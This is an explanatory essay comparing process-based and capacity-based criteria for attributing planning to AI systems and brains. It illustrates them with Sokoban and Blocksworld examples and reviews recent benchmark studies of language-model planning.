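# Process-based and capacity-based criteria for attributing planning to a system

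## What does it mean to say that a system plans?

Planning is working out which actions will lead to a goal, and in what order. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, in *Automated Planning and Acting*, describe it as "choosing and organizing the actions that can achieve a given objective". Psychologists test for it in patients, children and animals, and engineers build it into robots and software. In recent years, researchers have also asked whether some neural networks plan without being designed to.

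This question is hard to answer partly because people use the word "plan" by different rules. Under a *process criterion*, a system plans only if its choices come from a certain kind of internal process, typically one that simulates possible futures and compares them. Under a *capacity criterion*, a system plans if it has certain abilities, such as reaching goals it has not met before, whatever process produces them. A chess program that looks many moves ahead plans under either criterion. Systems that seem to have the abilities are harder to classify when their workings are unknown or look nothing like a comparison of futures.

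### A small level of Sokoban

Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s. The player walks around a warehouse one square at a time and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if that square is empty. Most of the difficulty comes from the fact that the player cannot pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner can never be moved again, and a box against a straight wall can be pushed along the wall but never away from it.

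In the text notation that Veger (2011) uses, # is a wall, @ the player, $ a box and a full stop a target. A very small level might look like this:

```
#####
#   #
#@$ #
#  .#
#####
```

The shortest solution is right, up, right, down. The first move pushes the box against the right-hand wall, the next two move the player to the square above it, and the last pushes it onto the target. Pushing the box into the top row or the left column loses the level, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it back out.

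A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, here the positions of the player and the box. The two cannot share a square, so the nine floor squares allow 9 × 8 = 72 states. In 8 of these the box is on the target. In 40 the box is in the top row or left column, and the level is lost. The remaining 24 are unsolved but still winnable. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. The *transition function*, usually written γ, gives the state that follows from a given state and action. Here it is the rules of the game.

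*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gives the usual definition of a planning task as a set of states S, a set of actions A, the transition function γ, a starting state s₀ and a set G of goal states. A sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T is a valid plan if each action is possible in the state where it is taken, so that s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) exists at every step, and the final state s_T belongs to G. *Current Trends in Automated Planning* (Nau, 2007) gives a looser definition that allows for events outside the agent's control, such as someone kicking the box, and for actions with more than one possible outcome. Neither definition specifies how a plan is produced, so a plan chosen by tossing a coin could be as valid as one chosen by a grandmaster.

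A *plan* is a sequence of future actions, or a representation of one, that leads towards a goal. A *policy* is a mapping from situations to actions, and some policies also take the goal as an input. Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, illustrates the difference with a dock robot. The plan is the list "take, move1, load, move2", while the policy is a set of pairs, with "take" for state s₀, "move1" for state s₁ and so on. If somebody shifts the Sokoban player back a square halfway through the plan "right, up, right, down", the remaining moves start from the wrong place and the plan fails, but a policy that covers all 24 winnable states still gives the right move.

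A *world model* is information a system can use to predict what state follows from a given state and action. A written copy of the rules counts, so a world model need not resemble a picture. *Search* means generating several possible plans or partial plans, estimating their outcomes and choosing among them.

Anyone can solve the nine-square level by eye, but full-sized levels are much harder. *Sokoban* (1999), a conference talk, put the number of possibilities at about 10⁹⁸, compared with 10¹³ for the fifteen-tile sliding puzzle. It gave a typical solution length of 260, with some solutions as long as 674. The game is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Researchers often use Sokoban to test planning because it is this hard and because mistakes can be irreversible.

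### Three systems, the same four moves

Suppose three systems each play the small level, and each plays right, up, right, down.

One program simulates moves using the rules and a copy of the board. Three moves are possible at the start (a wall blocks the left), so it tries each on the copy, then tries every possible move from each resulting state, until some sequence puts the box on the target. It finds that sequence at a depth of four and plays it. This is *decision-time planning*, because the computation happens when an action is due. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) calls this type of agent a "solver", meaning one that gets its behaviour from a model by an inference procedure, usually a search algorithm. It calls an agent that acts without a model a "controller".

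Another is a table with 24 rows, each listing a winnable state and a move. To play, it looks up the current state and makes the move listed there. It doesn't predict or compare anything. An engineer may have made the table by running the simulating program once from every state and saving the answers, in which case some planning did happen, but earlier and elsewhere. Ghallab and colleagues make this point about vending machines, driverless trains and factory robots, which have little need to deliberate because their surroundings are predictable and the designer has done it for them.

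The last is a neural network. Engineers trained it on many Sokoban levels, adjusting its connections according to the reward it earned. They didn't give it the rules or a search routine, so it is a *model-free agent*. It takes a board as input and outputs a move. It might contain something that works like the simulating program, something closer to a very large, approximate table, or neither. We can't tell which from four correct moves on one small level.

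### The two criteria as conditions

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give a clear statement of a process criterion. An agent plans if it

1. forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions;
2. evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences; and
3. acts under the influence of the plans.

This version deliberately omits an older requirement that the agent have an explicit world model. The agent only has to predict consequences somehow. Other versions require more. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish having a plan from searching, and count a process as search only if it generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A system that built one plan and kept repairing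 it could meet the conditions of Bush and colleagues without searching in this sense.

A capacity criterion lists abilities. A system plans if it can

1. reach goals it has not met before;
2. change course when conditions change; and
3. order subgoals that depend on one another.

The criteria for planning vary. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) describe their approach in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* as behaviourist. They look for success across many unfamiliar layouts, efficient learning from small amounts of data, and better results with extra thinking time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues check whether every action is legal, whether the final state satisfies the goal, and whether the system detects when no plan exists.

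The simulating program meets the process criterion by construction. Whether it has the abilities takes a test, and one extra piece of wall is enough to make one:

```
#####
#  ##
#@$ #
#  .#
#####
```

The old opening move now makes the puzzle unsolvable, because it pushes the box against the right-hand wall directly under the new block, where it can't be moved. Given the new board, the program searches further and finds a six-move solution: up, right, down, left, down, right. It also finds a solution if the target moves to the bottom left corner. It can handle dependent subgoals too, at least on small boards. If two boxes have to go into a dead-end alley, the first one in must go to the far end, and sequences that get this wrong never reach the goal.

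The table fails the process criterion, since it forms and evaluates no plans. It also does badly on capacity. Its rows list only the positions of the player and the box, so it makes the same fatal push whether or not the new block is there, and it sends the box to the bottom right wherever the target is. But if someone moves the box to another winnable square, the table has a row for that, so to this limited extent it does adapt to changed conditions. A bigger table, with rows for different walls and targets, would pass more of the tests. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme version of such a table, a machine that works entirely from stored answers. Anyone who holds a capacity criterion therefore has to say how new the goals and conditions must be, and new compared with what.

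Testing the network on enough new levels can show whether it meets the capacity criterion, but applying the process criterion requires examining its internal computation.

A system can also meet the process criterion but fail the capacity criterion. If the simulating program can look only five moves ahead, it still forms sequences, predicts where they lead and acts on the result, but it will never find the six-move solution. By the process criterion, it plans, but badly. As an example outside toy problems, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports cases in which Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, planned towards a wrong answer.

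### Definition, evidence and logical strength

People who argue about planning often conflate three questions: what planning is, what would be evidence of it, and whether a proposed condition is necessary, sufficient, or both.

The Tower of London test shows why the definition and the evidence need to stay apart. A person moves coloured beads between three pegs to match a target arrangement in as few moves as possible, and clinicians use the results to assess planning. Migacev, Mengers and colleagues (2026), in *No Plan, Yet Human*, ran a program called AICON on 24 of these problems. AICON comes from robotics and does not look ahead. At each step it computes which immediately available change would do most to reduce the mismatch with the goal, and makes that move. The problems on which it wasted moves tended to be the ones that gave trouble to people with Parkinson's disease, and it predicted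 their difficulties better than a baseline that searches ahead. For healthy people the search baseline did at least as well as AICON. (AICON's advantage was statistically significant for the Parkinson's and stroke patients, but not for people with mild cognitive impairment.)

Someone who thinks of planning as an inner process can keep that definition but should probably treat a decent score on this test as weaker evidence of planning than it first seemed, because a program with no lookahead can work through the same problems. For someone who holds a capacity criterion, passing a well-designed test nearly amounts to planning, and the only worry is whether the test was broad enough.

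Evidence about inner process also has gaps. Researchers often use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read certain information from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers test for use with an *intervention*, in which they change the activity and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Some assessments collect evidence about both behaviour and inner process. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) includes one question about whether a system can solve multi-step puzzles such as Sokoban, and another about whether monitoring its internals could reveal it considering several alternatives.

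Criteria for planning also differ in logical strength. A condition is *necessary* if nothing plans without meeting it, and *sufficient* if everything that meets it plans. Bush and colleagues treat their conditions as both. In their most general form, though, the process criterion gives a necessary condition and the capacity criterion gives a sufficient one. The two contradict each other only if some system has the abilities but lacks the process.

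So the disagreement is partly about whether such a system exists or could exist, and partly about what to call it if it does. Guez and colleagues consider a hypothetical deep network trained on examples to imitate a planning algorithm almost perfectly. They ask whether a definition of planning should exclude it, and decline to adopt one that depends on an agent's inner workings. Bush and colleagues, who studied a network of the same design as the one Guez and colleagues built, thought that its behaviour only partly answered the question of whether it plans, since other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour in the environments tested.

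### What depends on the choice

The choice of criterion decides which experiments are worth running. To apply a capacity criterion, researchers test the system on a new level, an extra wall or a goal it wasn't trained on, and a probe gives at most a clue about why it succeeded. If the criterion is about process, the main evidence comes from probes and interventions, and good play on new levels is a reason to start examining the system's internals.

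It also affects what we can expect of the system elsewhere. If the simulating program has the right rules and enough time, the way it works gives us good reason to think it will solve levels it has never seen. Four correct moves from the table don't support that expectation. Evidence about abilities can also carry over to other tests of ability less well than one would guess. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested language models on tasks in five domains. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to write a complete plan first, but the best result was 40% when the models acted step by step through a set of tools. Yet with enough tool calls, the step-by-step version is never harder, because an agent can fetch the task description, write the whole plan and then carry it out. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is now well behind the best current models,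 so the percentages will date quickly.

Taufeeque and colleagues have a safety reason to focus on process. A network that has learned to pursue goals by internal reasoning may have learned a different goal from the one its designers trained it for, and the difference might not show in familiar situations. Understanding how the network plans and represents its objective could help people detect or correct the mismatch.

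## What inner process would a system need in order to count as planning?

People who hold a process criterion agree that planning depends on how a system chooses, but they disagree about how much has to happen inside it. Some require a simulation run on a separate model of the world, while the loosest definition below requires only a plan that guides the system's actions.

### Four definitions

The strictest criterion comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward. Guez and colleagues note that many definitions of planning require "some explicit deliberation using a model". This is typically a *forward model*, a world model that the system runs forwards in time to consider possible future situations before picking a suitable sequence of actions. The simulating Sokoban program does this, and so does MuZero, a game-playing program that Bush and colleagues give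 as an example. MuZero runs an algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search on its model of the game. The algorithm explores many continuations from the current position, focuses on the moves that have done well so far, and uses the results to choose a move.

Researchers in this field also use "planning" for computation that happens long before the choice. For example, an agent might practise on simulated games during training and store what it learns as a better policy. Bush and colleagues set aside this *background planning*, which includes filling in the 24-row table in advance.

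*Search*, as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, doesn't need an exact forward model. A network may judge its options by rules of thumb or with a model that covers only part of the situation, and its plans may be incomplete. But it must select among competing plans. Search is stricter in this respect than explicit deliberation, which a system could do by running only one future through a forward model, so the order from strict to loose is only rough.

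Bush and colleagues require a system to form plans, evaluate them and act under their influence, but they do not require competition. They consider their definition very similar to one from neuroscience, on which planning means selecting actions "in terms of the desirability of their outcomes". However, the neuroscience definition covers the choice of a single action, so an agent that predicts the result of each available move and takes the best one would qualify, whereas Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of actions.

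Loosest of all is what Taufeeque and colleagues call a *causally represented plan*. Let z_t be the activity inside the system at time t, s_k a state it might be in at some later time k, and a_k the action it will take there. The system has a causally represented plan if there is a simple function m such that

- a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), on average, for later times k; and
- changing z_t changes the later actions in the way that m predicts.

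A probe must be able to predict the system's coming actions from its present activity, and intervening on that activity must redirect those actions. The probe has to be simple, such as logistic regression, because a powerful one might solve the puzzle by itself, and its success would then not be evidence about the system.

This definition doesn't require alternatives or evaluation. A machine that plays back a recording of "right, up, right, down" meets it, since anyone can read the recording in advance, and editing it changes the moves. The 24-row table also meets it unless we treat the rows as fixed wiring rather than current activity, since we can read and edit them too. Taufeeque and colleagues offer the definition as an account of having a plan, not of searching for one. That seems the right use for it, because as a criterion for planning it would include too many systems.

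### What "explicit" might mean

Much of the strictness of explicit deliberation comes from the word "explicit", which people use for several different contrasts.

"Explicit" sometimes means programmed rather than learned. Bush and colleagues sort agents by how much of the world model and search algorithm engineers built by hand. They list the models of both AlphaZero and MuZero as explicit, although AlphaZero, a program for chess and similar games, starts with the rules and MuZero learns its model. They also write that a search algorithm is explicit if it relies on handcrafted elements, yet their table lists an agent named Thinker as having an explicit search algorithm that is "fully learned". Perhaps they mean that engineers gave the agent a separate component for the job, whether or not that component was then trained. If so, explicitness is largely a fact about the system's history, and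 it is hard to see why planning should depend on that, since an engineer could write the same computation that training produces in another agent.

"Explicit" can also suggest symbols: a written list of rules, say, as opposed to information spread over the strengths of a network's connections. But Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, use the word for a world model that exists only in the connections. Their proposed circuit, the *spacetime attractor*, works like this in a maze:

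1. Each unit stands for one location at one delay, for example "this square, three moves from now".
2. Units at neighbouring delays excite each other if a single move links their locations. Units for different locations at the same delay inhibit each other, since an animal can't be in two places at once.
3. Inputs mark where the animal is now and where there will be reward at each future time.
4. The activity starts out diffuse and settles into a stable pattern that traces one path through space and time. The animal takes the first step of that path, and the pattern shifts along by one.

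Jensen and colleagues give the example of someone with a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket for a film in four. The unit for the restaurant receives a reward input at delay two, the unit for the cinema receives one at delay four, and the network settles on a route that reaches each place at the right time. The connections function as a forward model, but the circuit has no separate part that simulates one move after another.

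Planning processes also differ in whether they follow one branch at a time or weigh many in parallel. According to Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, cognitive scientists mainly model human planning as the search of a decision tree. Jensen and colleagues contrast their circuit with the usual sequential search. In a maze with separate paths to the goal, units for the alternative paths are active together at first and compete until one path wins. When one path was shorter, the network reliably settled on it, unless its activity started close to the pattern for the longer one. It is debatable whether this is search in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense. The circuit represents rival plans, and reward affects which one wins, but no distinct step scores each plan and picks the highest.

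In *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026) start from recordings in which frontal cortex represents several elements of a sequence at the same time. They consider this a challenge to classical models of sequential planning. However, these elements are steps of a single plan, and only evidence that the brain represents several plans would show that it compares alternatives.

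Finally, a simulated future can be complete or partial. A chess program usually stops simulating long before checkmate and estimates how good the position is. A system can also leave out part of the state. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues count a sequence of box movements as a plan, because it contains most of the information needed to solve a level. On the original nine-square level, the plan would be "push right, push down", and the player's walk around the box can be worked out from it.

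Leaving things out has a price, as the level with the extra block shows:

```
#####
#  ##
#@$ #
#  .#
#####
```

A model that tracks only the box would predict that both "push right, push down" and "push down, push right" reach the target. Only the second works, because the first would require the player to stand inside the new block. Requiring complete simulated futures for planning would exclude a system that uses this box-only model, but it would also exclude most human planning. It seems better to say that such a system plans but sometimes makes mistakes.

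### One plan, repaired

Suppose a system stores only one route for the box. On this level it starts with "push right, push down". It checks each push by working out where the player would have to stand, and finds that the push down is impossible. Its repair rule swaps a faulty push with the one before it, so it overwrites the old route with "push down, push right". It checks again, finds no fault and starts to move. It never held two routes at once or scored either one.

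The system meets the three conditions of Bush and colleagues, who accept "avoiding or improving bad plans" as evidence of evaluation. It also has a causally represented plan. If it checks by applying the rules to a copy of the board, it deliberates with a forward model as well.

It is harder to say whether the system searched. It generated two routes, one after the other, and kept the one that passed. Depth-first search, a standard algorithm, also follows a single line until it fails, then backs up and tries another. But depth-first search keeps track of the options it has yet to try, so on a small level it can try them all and, if none works, establish that there is no solution. The repairing system has only its current route and a rule for fixing it. If the swapped route had a fault in the same place, the system would swap the pushes back, and it could repeat this forever.

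Taufeeque and colleagues call "selection among competing plans" the key feature of search, though they don't say that the competing plans must exist at the same time. They found neither simultaneous plans nor a mechanism for choosing between them in their Sokoban network, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search. By that standard, the repairing system doesn't search either.

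The same system could instead check routes with a sort of alarm, learned in training, that goes off whenever a route takes a box underneath a block and triggers the same repair. It would then no longer use a forward model in any ordinary sense. Whether it would still meet the conditions of Bush and colleagues depends on whether the alarm predicts consequences or just reacts to a pattern. They require the agent to predict "regardless of the method used", which leaves this open. The table compares both versions with the machine that plays back a recording.

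| Definition | Repairs its route using the rules | Repairs its route using a learned alarm | Plays back a recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit deliberation with a forward model | Yes | No | No |
| Search (Taufeeque and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Three conditions (Bush and colleagues) | Yes | If the alarm counts as a prediction | No |
| Causally represented plan (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

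Someone who drafts a train journey, notices that a connection is too tight and changes it is surely planning, even if they never had a second itinerary in mind. Search therefore seems too strict as a definition of planning in general. Of the four definitions, the three conditions probably come closest to ordinary usage, but the learned alarm is a problem for them. They exclude very little if every useful reaction to a bad pattern counts as a prediction, and they come closer to requiring a world model if a prediction has to specify the next state.

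### Why look inside at all?

One reason to look inside a system is that good results can come from luck or training. A player that picks among the four directions at random has a 1 in 256 chance of playing right, up, right, down. Luck is a fairly weak reason, though, since testing on a few more levels would expose it. Training is a stronger one, because an agent trained on a huge number of levels might learn so many rules of thumb that it plays unfamiliar levels well without considering the future at all. Bush and colleagues had this worry about the Sokoban network.

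Guez and colleagues separate the mechanism of looking ahead from its effect, foresight. Under a process criterion, an agent may show foresight after enough training, but it hasn't planned unless it also looks ahead. This position is consistent, but it doesn't explain why looking ahead should matter if the agent already shows foresight.

A better reason is that knowing the process can help us predict where a system will fail. Jensen and colleagues compared their spacetime attractor with two simpler agents. A *temporal-difference learner* learns a value for each location from past rewards. An agent with a *successor representation* stores which locations tend to follow which, and combines this with the rewards of the current trial. All three could solve a maze whose goal never moved. When the goal changed between trials, the temporal-difference learner's values were out of date, but the other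 two still coped. When the goal moved during a trial, the successor representation also fell short, because it averages reward over the whole trial and so discards information about when each location is worth visiting. The attractor, which represents each future time separately, could intercept the moving goal.

Someone who knows what each agent stores could predict these differences, but an observer who had seen only the fixed goal would have had no reason to expect them. Jensen and colleagues gave the attractor the true rewards as an input, so the comparison tests only how well an agent uses information about future rewards, not how well it discovers those rewards.

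It also supports studying how a system chooses more strongly than it supports reserving the word "planning" for certain ways of choosing, which is the conclusion defenders of a process criterion need. The predictions come from knowing the particular algorithm, and knowing only that a system plans would tell us much less. Planners have their own characteristic failures. For example, the program that looks only five moves ahead misses the six-move solution, and the repairing system can swap the same two pushes forever.

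Some tests that measure only behaviour also describe planning as an inner process. For *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) built 100 short computer games modelled on popular ones and had three people rate how much planning each game demands, from 0 to 5. The scale measures the need to simulate future states and the depth of the "search tree". Whack-a-Mole gets 0, because thinking ahead gives no advantage. A task that needs sequences of two or three steps gets 2, a puzzle about sorting coloured water between tubes gets 3, and high-level chess or Go gets 4. Games such as grand strategy, where the player balances several goals under uncertainty, get 5. The 100 games averaged just under 1, so most demand little planning by this measure.

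Ying and colleagues then compared the scores of 106 people with those of seven AI models, all since overtaken by newer ones. The models did worse on games that demanded more planning. Poor lookahead would explain this, but the scores don't show how the models or the people chose their moves. The ratings describe the thinking a game seems to require, and a player who has memorised good replies to common positions could do well at a game rated 4 without searching.

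## What would a system have to be able to do in order to count as planning?

Someone who holds a capacity criterion must say which abilities matter and find tests that a player can't pass by luck or from memory, but doesn't need to know how the player chose its moves. The earlier list covered new goals, changed conditions and dependent subgoals, and should probably also include recognising that a goal can't be reached, because a system without this ability will keep working on a hopeless task until something stops it.

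### Four abilities and three blocks

Blocksworld, one of the oldest test problems in AI planning, is small enough to illustrate all four. An arm moves blocks around on a table. It can hold one block at a time, and it can lift a block only if nothing is on top. It has four actions: picking a block up from the table, putting it down there, stacking it on another block and unstacking it again. Suppose the blocks start as on the left and should end up as on the right:

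```
start       goal

             A
C            B
A  B         C
```

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and a system that tries to finish them one at a time has to undo its own work whichever it picks first. If it begins with A on B, it unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B. It then has to take A off again to get B onto C. If it begins with B on C, it needs only two moves, but A is then at the bottom of a tower of three, which the system has to dismantle to reach it.

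A system that carries on like this eventually reaches the goal, after 10 moves in the first case and 14 in the second. The shortest plan takes six: unstack C and put it down, pick up B and stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B. This plan starts working towards A on B by freeing A, switches to B on C, and then returns to A on B. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly. To test whether a system can *coordinate subgoals*, we can give it tasks where finishing any one subgoal first means undoing it later, and count the moves it wastes.

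A single domain isn't enough for this, though. The rule "put every block on the table, then build from the bottom up" also produces the six-move plan. It solves every solvable Blocksworld task, if not always in the fewest moves, but it doesn't help in Sokoban. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) examined the written reasoning of Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it often used this rule.

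*Reaching novel goals* means finding actions that lead from a given start to a goal when the system hasn't seen that combination before. The obvious test is to keep some combinations out of training. Three blocks allow only 13 arrangements, so there are 156 pairs of a start and a different goal, and a system could easily have seen them all. Ten blocks allow about 59 million arrangements.

*Replanning* means changing course when the old plan stops working, so we can test for it by changing something without warning partway through the plan. If someone moves C onto B just after the arm has put C on the table, the next step of the six-move plan is impossible, and the system should clear B first. A policy with an entry for every arrangement would also pass this test, just as the 24-row Sokoban table still worked after a box was displaced. Changing the rules or the surroundings is a harder test.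 Experiments on animals often change the value of a reward instead.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a good recovery. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) compared ways of revising travel itineraries after disruptions. Replanning from scratch, with a language model and a constraint solver, had the highest success rate when several things went wrong at once. After a single disruption, a method that repaired the existing plan succeeded about as often and kept more of the original trip.

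*Recognising that a goal can't be reached* means, for example, recognising that no plan exists if C is too heavy to lift, because the arm can then never free A. A fair test mixes solvable and unsolvable tasks and counts errors on both, since a system that always answers "impossible" would be right about every unsolvable task.

### 1,800 attempts checked against a hidden model

In a study published in October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues treated planning as a set of properties of behaviour, including most of those above. They described 50 tasks to language models in ordinary prose and kept a formal model of each task hidden. A program checked every action and plan against the hidden formal model.

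Each of the five domains has ten tasks. Three domains are standard: Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot with two hands carries balls between rooms) and Logistics (trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages). The other two, which the team invented, involve assigning internet traffic to servers and placing patients in hospital beds. The shortest plans range from 2 to 63 actions. Two tasks in each domain have no solution, usually because of a small change such as removing the only truck in the destination city. To make it harder for models to recall published solutions, the team replaced object names in the standard domains with random strings but kept the action names.

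The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, in versions from July and August 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, from early 2025. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without built-in extended reasoning because other researchers had designed the tested prompting methods for such models. All four were well out of date when the study appeared.

Two thirds of the 1,800 attempts were offline. In these, each model, with each of six prompting methods, had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the 600 online attempts, the model used one of three agent designs and acted step by step with tools. It could inspect the current state at any time, but a single impossible action ended the attempt.

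GPT-4o achieved both of the best results mentioned earlier, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks offline (78%) and 16 online (40%). Impossible actions caused most of the failures. They appeared in 46% to 64% of offline plans for solvable tasks, depending on the prompting method, and ended about two thirds of the online attempts. Of the plans that succeeded, 83% were as short as possible.

The models recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. Of the 22 offline recognitions, 13 came from one Gripper task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, a model wrongly declared the task impossible only once.

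Tree of Thoughts, one of the prompting methods, is relevant to the process criterion because it builds search into the combined system of model and method. The model proposes several continuations of a partial plan, scores them and keeps the best. This used about 22 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as asking for a plan directly, and it solved fewer tasks for three of the four models. The size of those drops is uncertain, because with 40 solvable tasks and one run of each, a difference between prompting methods had to reach at least 25 points to be statistically secure, and none did.

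### Performance, disposition and capacity

The gap between 31 and 16 solved tasks is easier to interpret if we separate three things. *Performance* is how well a system does on a particular test. A *disposition* is what it tends to do in a certain kind of situation. A *capacity* is what it can do in the right circumstances. Someone who can plan a week of meals but always shops on impulse has the capacity without the disposition.

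GPT-4o could evidently produce many of the plans, because it did so offline, and it was free to do the same online before acting. But the agents mostly acted one step at a time. Across all the models, only 7.3% of actions came after a fresh look at the state, although the instructions advised looking when unsure. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think overconfident commitment is the likely cause. If so, the online shortfall mostly reflects disposition rather than capacity. A company about to deploy the agent should care about the online score, but the offline score is more informative for a capacity criterion.

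Capacity criteria are also limited because they classify systems but not occasions. Under such a criterion, a commuter who can plan counts as a system that plans, even on a morning when they walk to work out of habit, without planning. A process criterion can distinguish that morning from one when the commuter plans the route.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, make a similar distinction between performance and competence, which they define as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They call the assumption that a language model must lack a competence if it fails a test of it *auxiliary oversight*. We don't usually assume this about people, since a student may know the material and still fail the exam because of nerves.

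Millière and Rathkopf identify three kinds of auxiliary factor that can affect a language model's performance. A task may make an irrelevant demand. For example, models did worse on letter puzzles when researchers shuffled the alphabet, perhaps because the shuffled version required counting positions, which those models did badly. A model may also have too little computation to succeed when it has to answer at once, but enough when it can write out its reasoning. Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic formed a general method for the sums but kept making errors until further training removed their memorised answers.

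A recent test of planning shows how large such effects can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules, infer the goal and plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, compares Astra's scores in two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a game. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness also kept its earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the other. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), similar changes had already helped the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, Sol solved all six levels of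 a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

The 17.5% score was a very poor measure of Astra's ability to plan. Still, memory may be relevant here, since a player who learns the rules by playing has to remember them. ARC Prize expects a future human-level AI to manage with the standard harness, and now publishes both scores. It also tested Astra in a third setup where the model could run code. Astra wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games, so the system that planned was arguably the model together with its programs.

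Someone could excuse any failure by appealing to auxiliary factors. The best safeguard is to change only the suspected factor and see whether the failures go away, as they did when Astra kept its reasoning.

### Disguised names and newer models

Disguising the names in a task is an old way to check whether a model works from the rules or from familiar words. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, took 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced more and more of the names with meaningless tokens, without changing the possible moves or the shortest solutions. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, produced valid plans for 67.5% of the tasks with the ordinary names and 40.0% with every name disguised. The drop could mean that the model relied on what it associates with words like "stack". It could also mean that the model can plan but loses track of nonsense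 words, in which case that difficulty would be an auxiliary factor.

Stronger models lose much less when the names in a task are changed. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They compared language models, working without tools, with leading classical planners, programs that search for a plan using the task's formal rules. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 245. The best classical planner, with half an hour per task, solved 234. With all names replaced by random strings, GPT-5 solved 152 and Gemini solved 231.

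In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the disguised domains, including Sokoban and Blocksworld, so it may have drawn on what it had read about them. If its success depended mainly on recognition, we would expect bigger losses in the four domains it never recognised, but it lost seven tasks in each group. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, and models now score close to the maximum on some older tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, without help, averaged about 97% on four sets of tasks from the benchmark PlanBench, two of them disguised.

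Models released in late 2026 are also far better at recognising impossible goals. For *BANGLAPLAN*, Masud, Alam and Islam (2026) wrote 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla, 256 of which have no solution. In one, a student must spend 10 minutes printing her exam card at a shop that opens at 8:00, then travel for 25 minutes. She can make it if the gate closes at 8:45, but not if it closes at 8:30. GPT-6.1 Sol identified 99.6% of the impossible problems and wrongly rejected 0.8% of the solvable ones.

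The results for Qwen3.5-27B show why both numbers matter. With its thinking mode off, it caught 64.1% of the impossible problems but also rejected 41.0% of the solvable ones. With thinking on, the same network caught 90.2% and rejected 2.0%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 8.9% in the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, because the student only has to add up some times, whereas showing that a Sokoban level has no solution can take an exhaustive search.

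The best models score near the maximum on unfamiliar games. By late November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98%. Cheaper models from the same months scored far lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 3%. Open-weight models have also been weak at recovering from faults. *When Tools Fail* (2026) tested such models on tasks where a tool breaks or returns obviously wrong data. Five of them averaged between 22% and 37% success, and a hint raised each average by one to six points. Since the hint helped, the models probably failed some of the tasks because they didn't notice the fault, not because they couldn't find a way around it.

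### Where to draw the line

A fully stated capacity criterion specifies a class of tasks T, conditions C and a threshold p. Relative to these, a system plans if it succeeds on at least a share p of the tasks in T under C. T determines how many goals there are and how new they must be, and C covers time, memory and tools. Formal definitions of a general agent specify some of these parameters, with a set of goals and a permitted failure rate, but the ordinary meaning of "planning" doesn't specify their values.

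The choice between process-based and capacity-based criteria matters in practice. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) gave seven models sliding puzzles on a four-by-four board with up to three blocked squares. Each model had to return the shortest complete solution in one response, without tools or feedback. The main set had 320 boards with shortest solutions of 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves, and a harder set had 80 boards with shortest solutions of 50 or 60. Each model tried every board three times.

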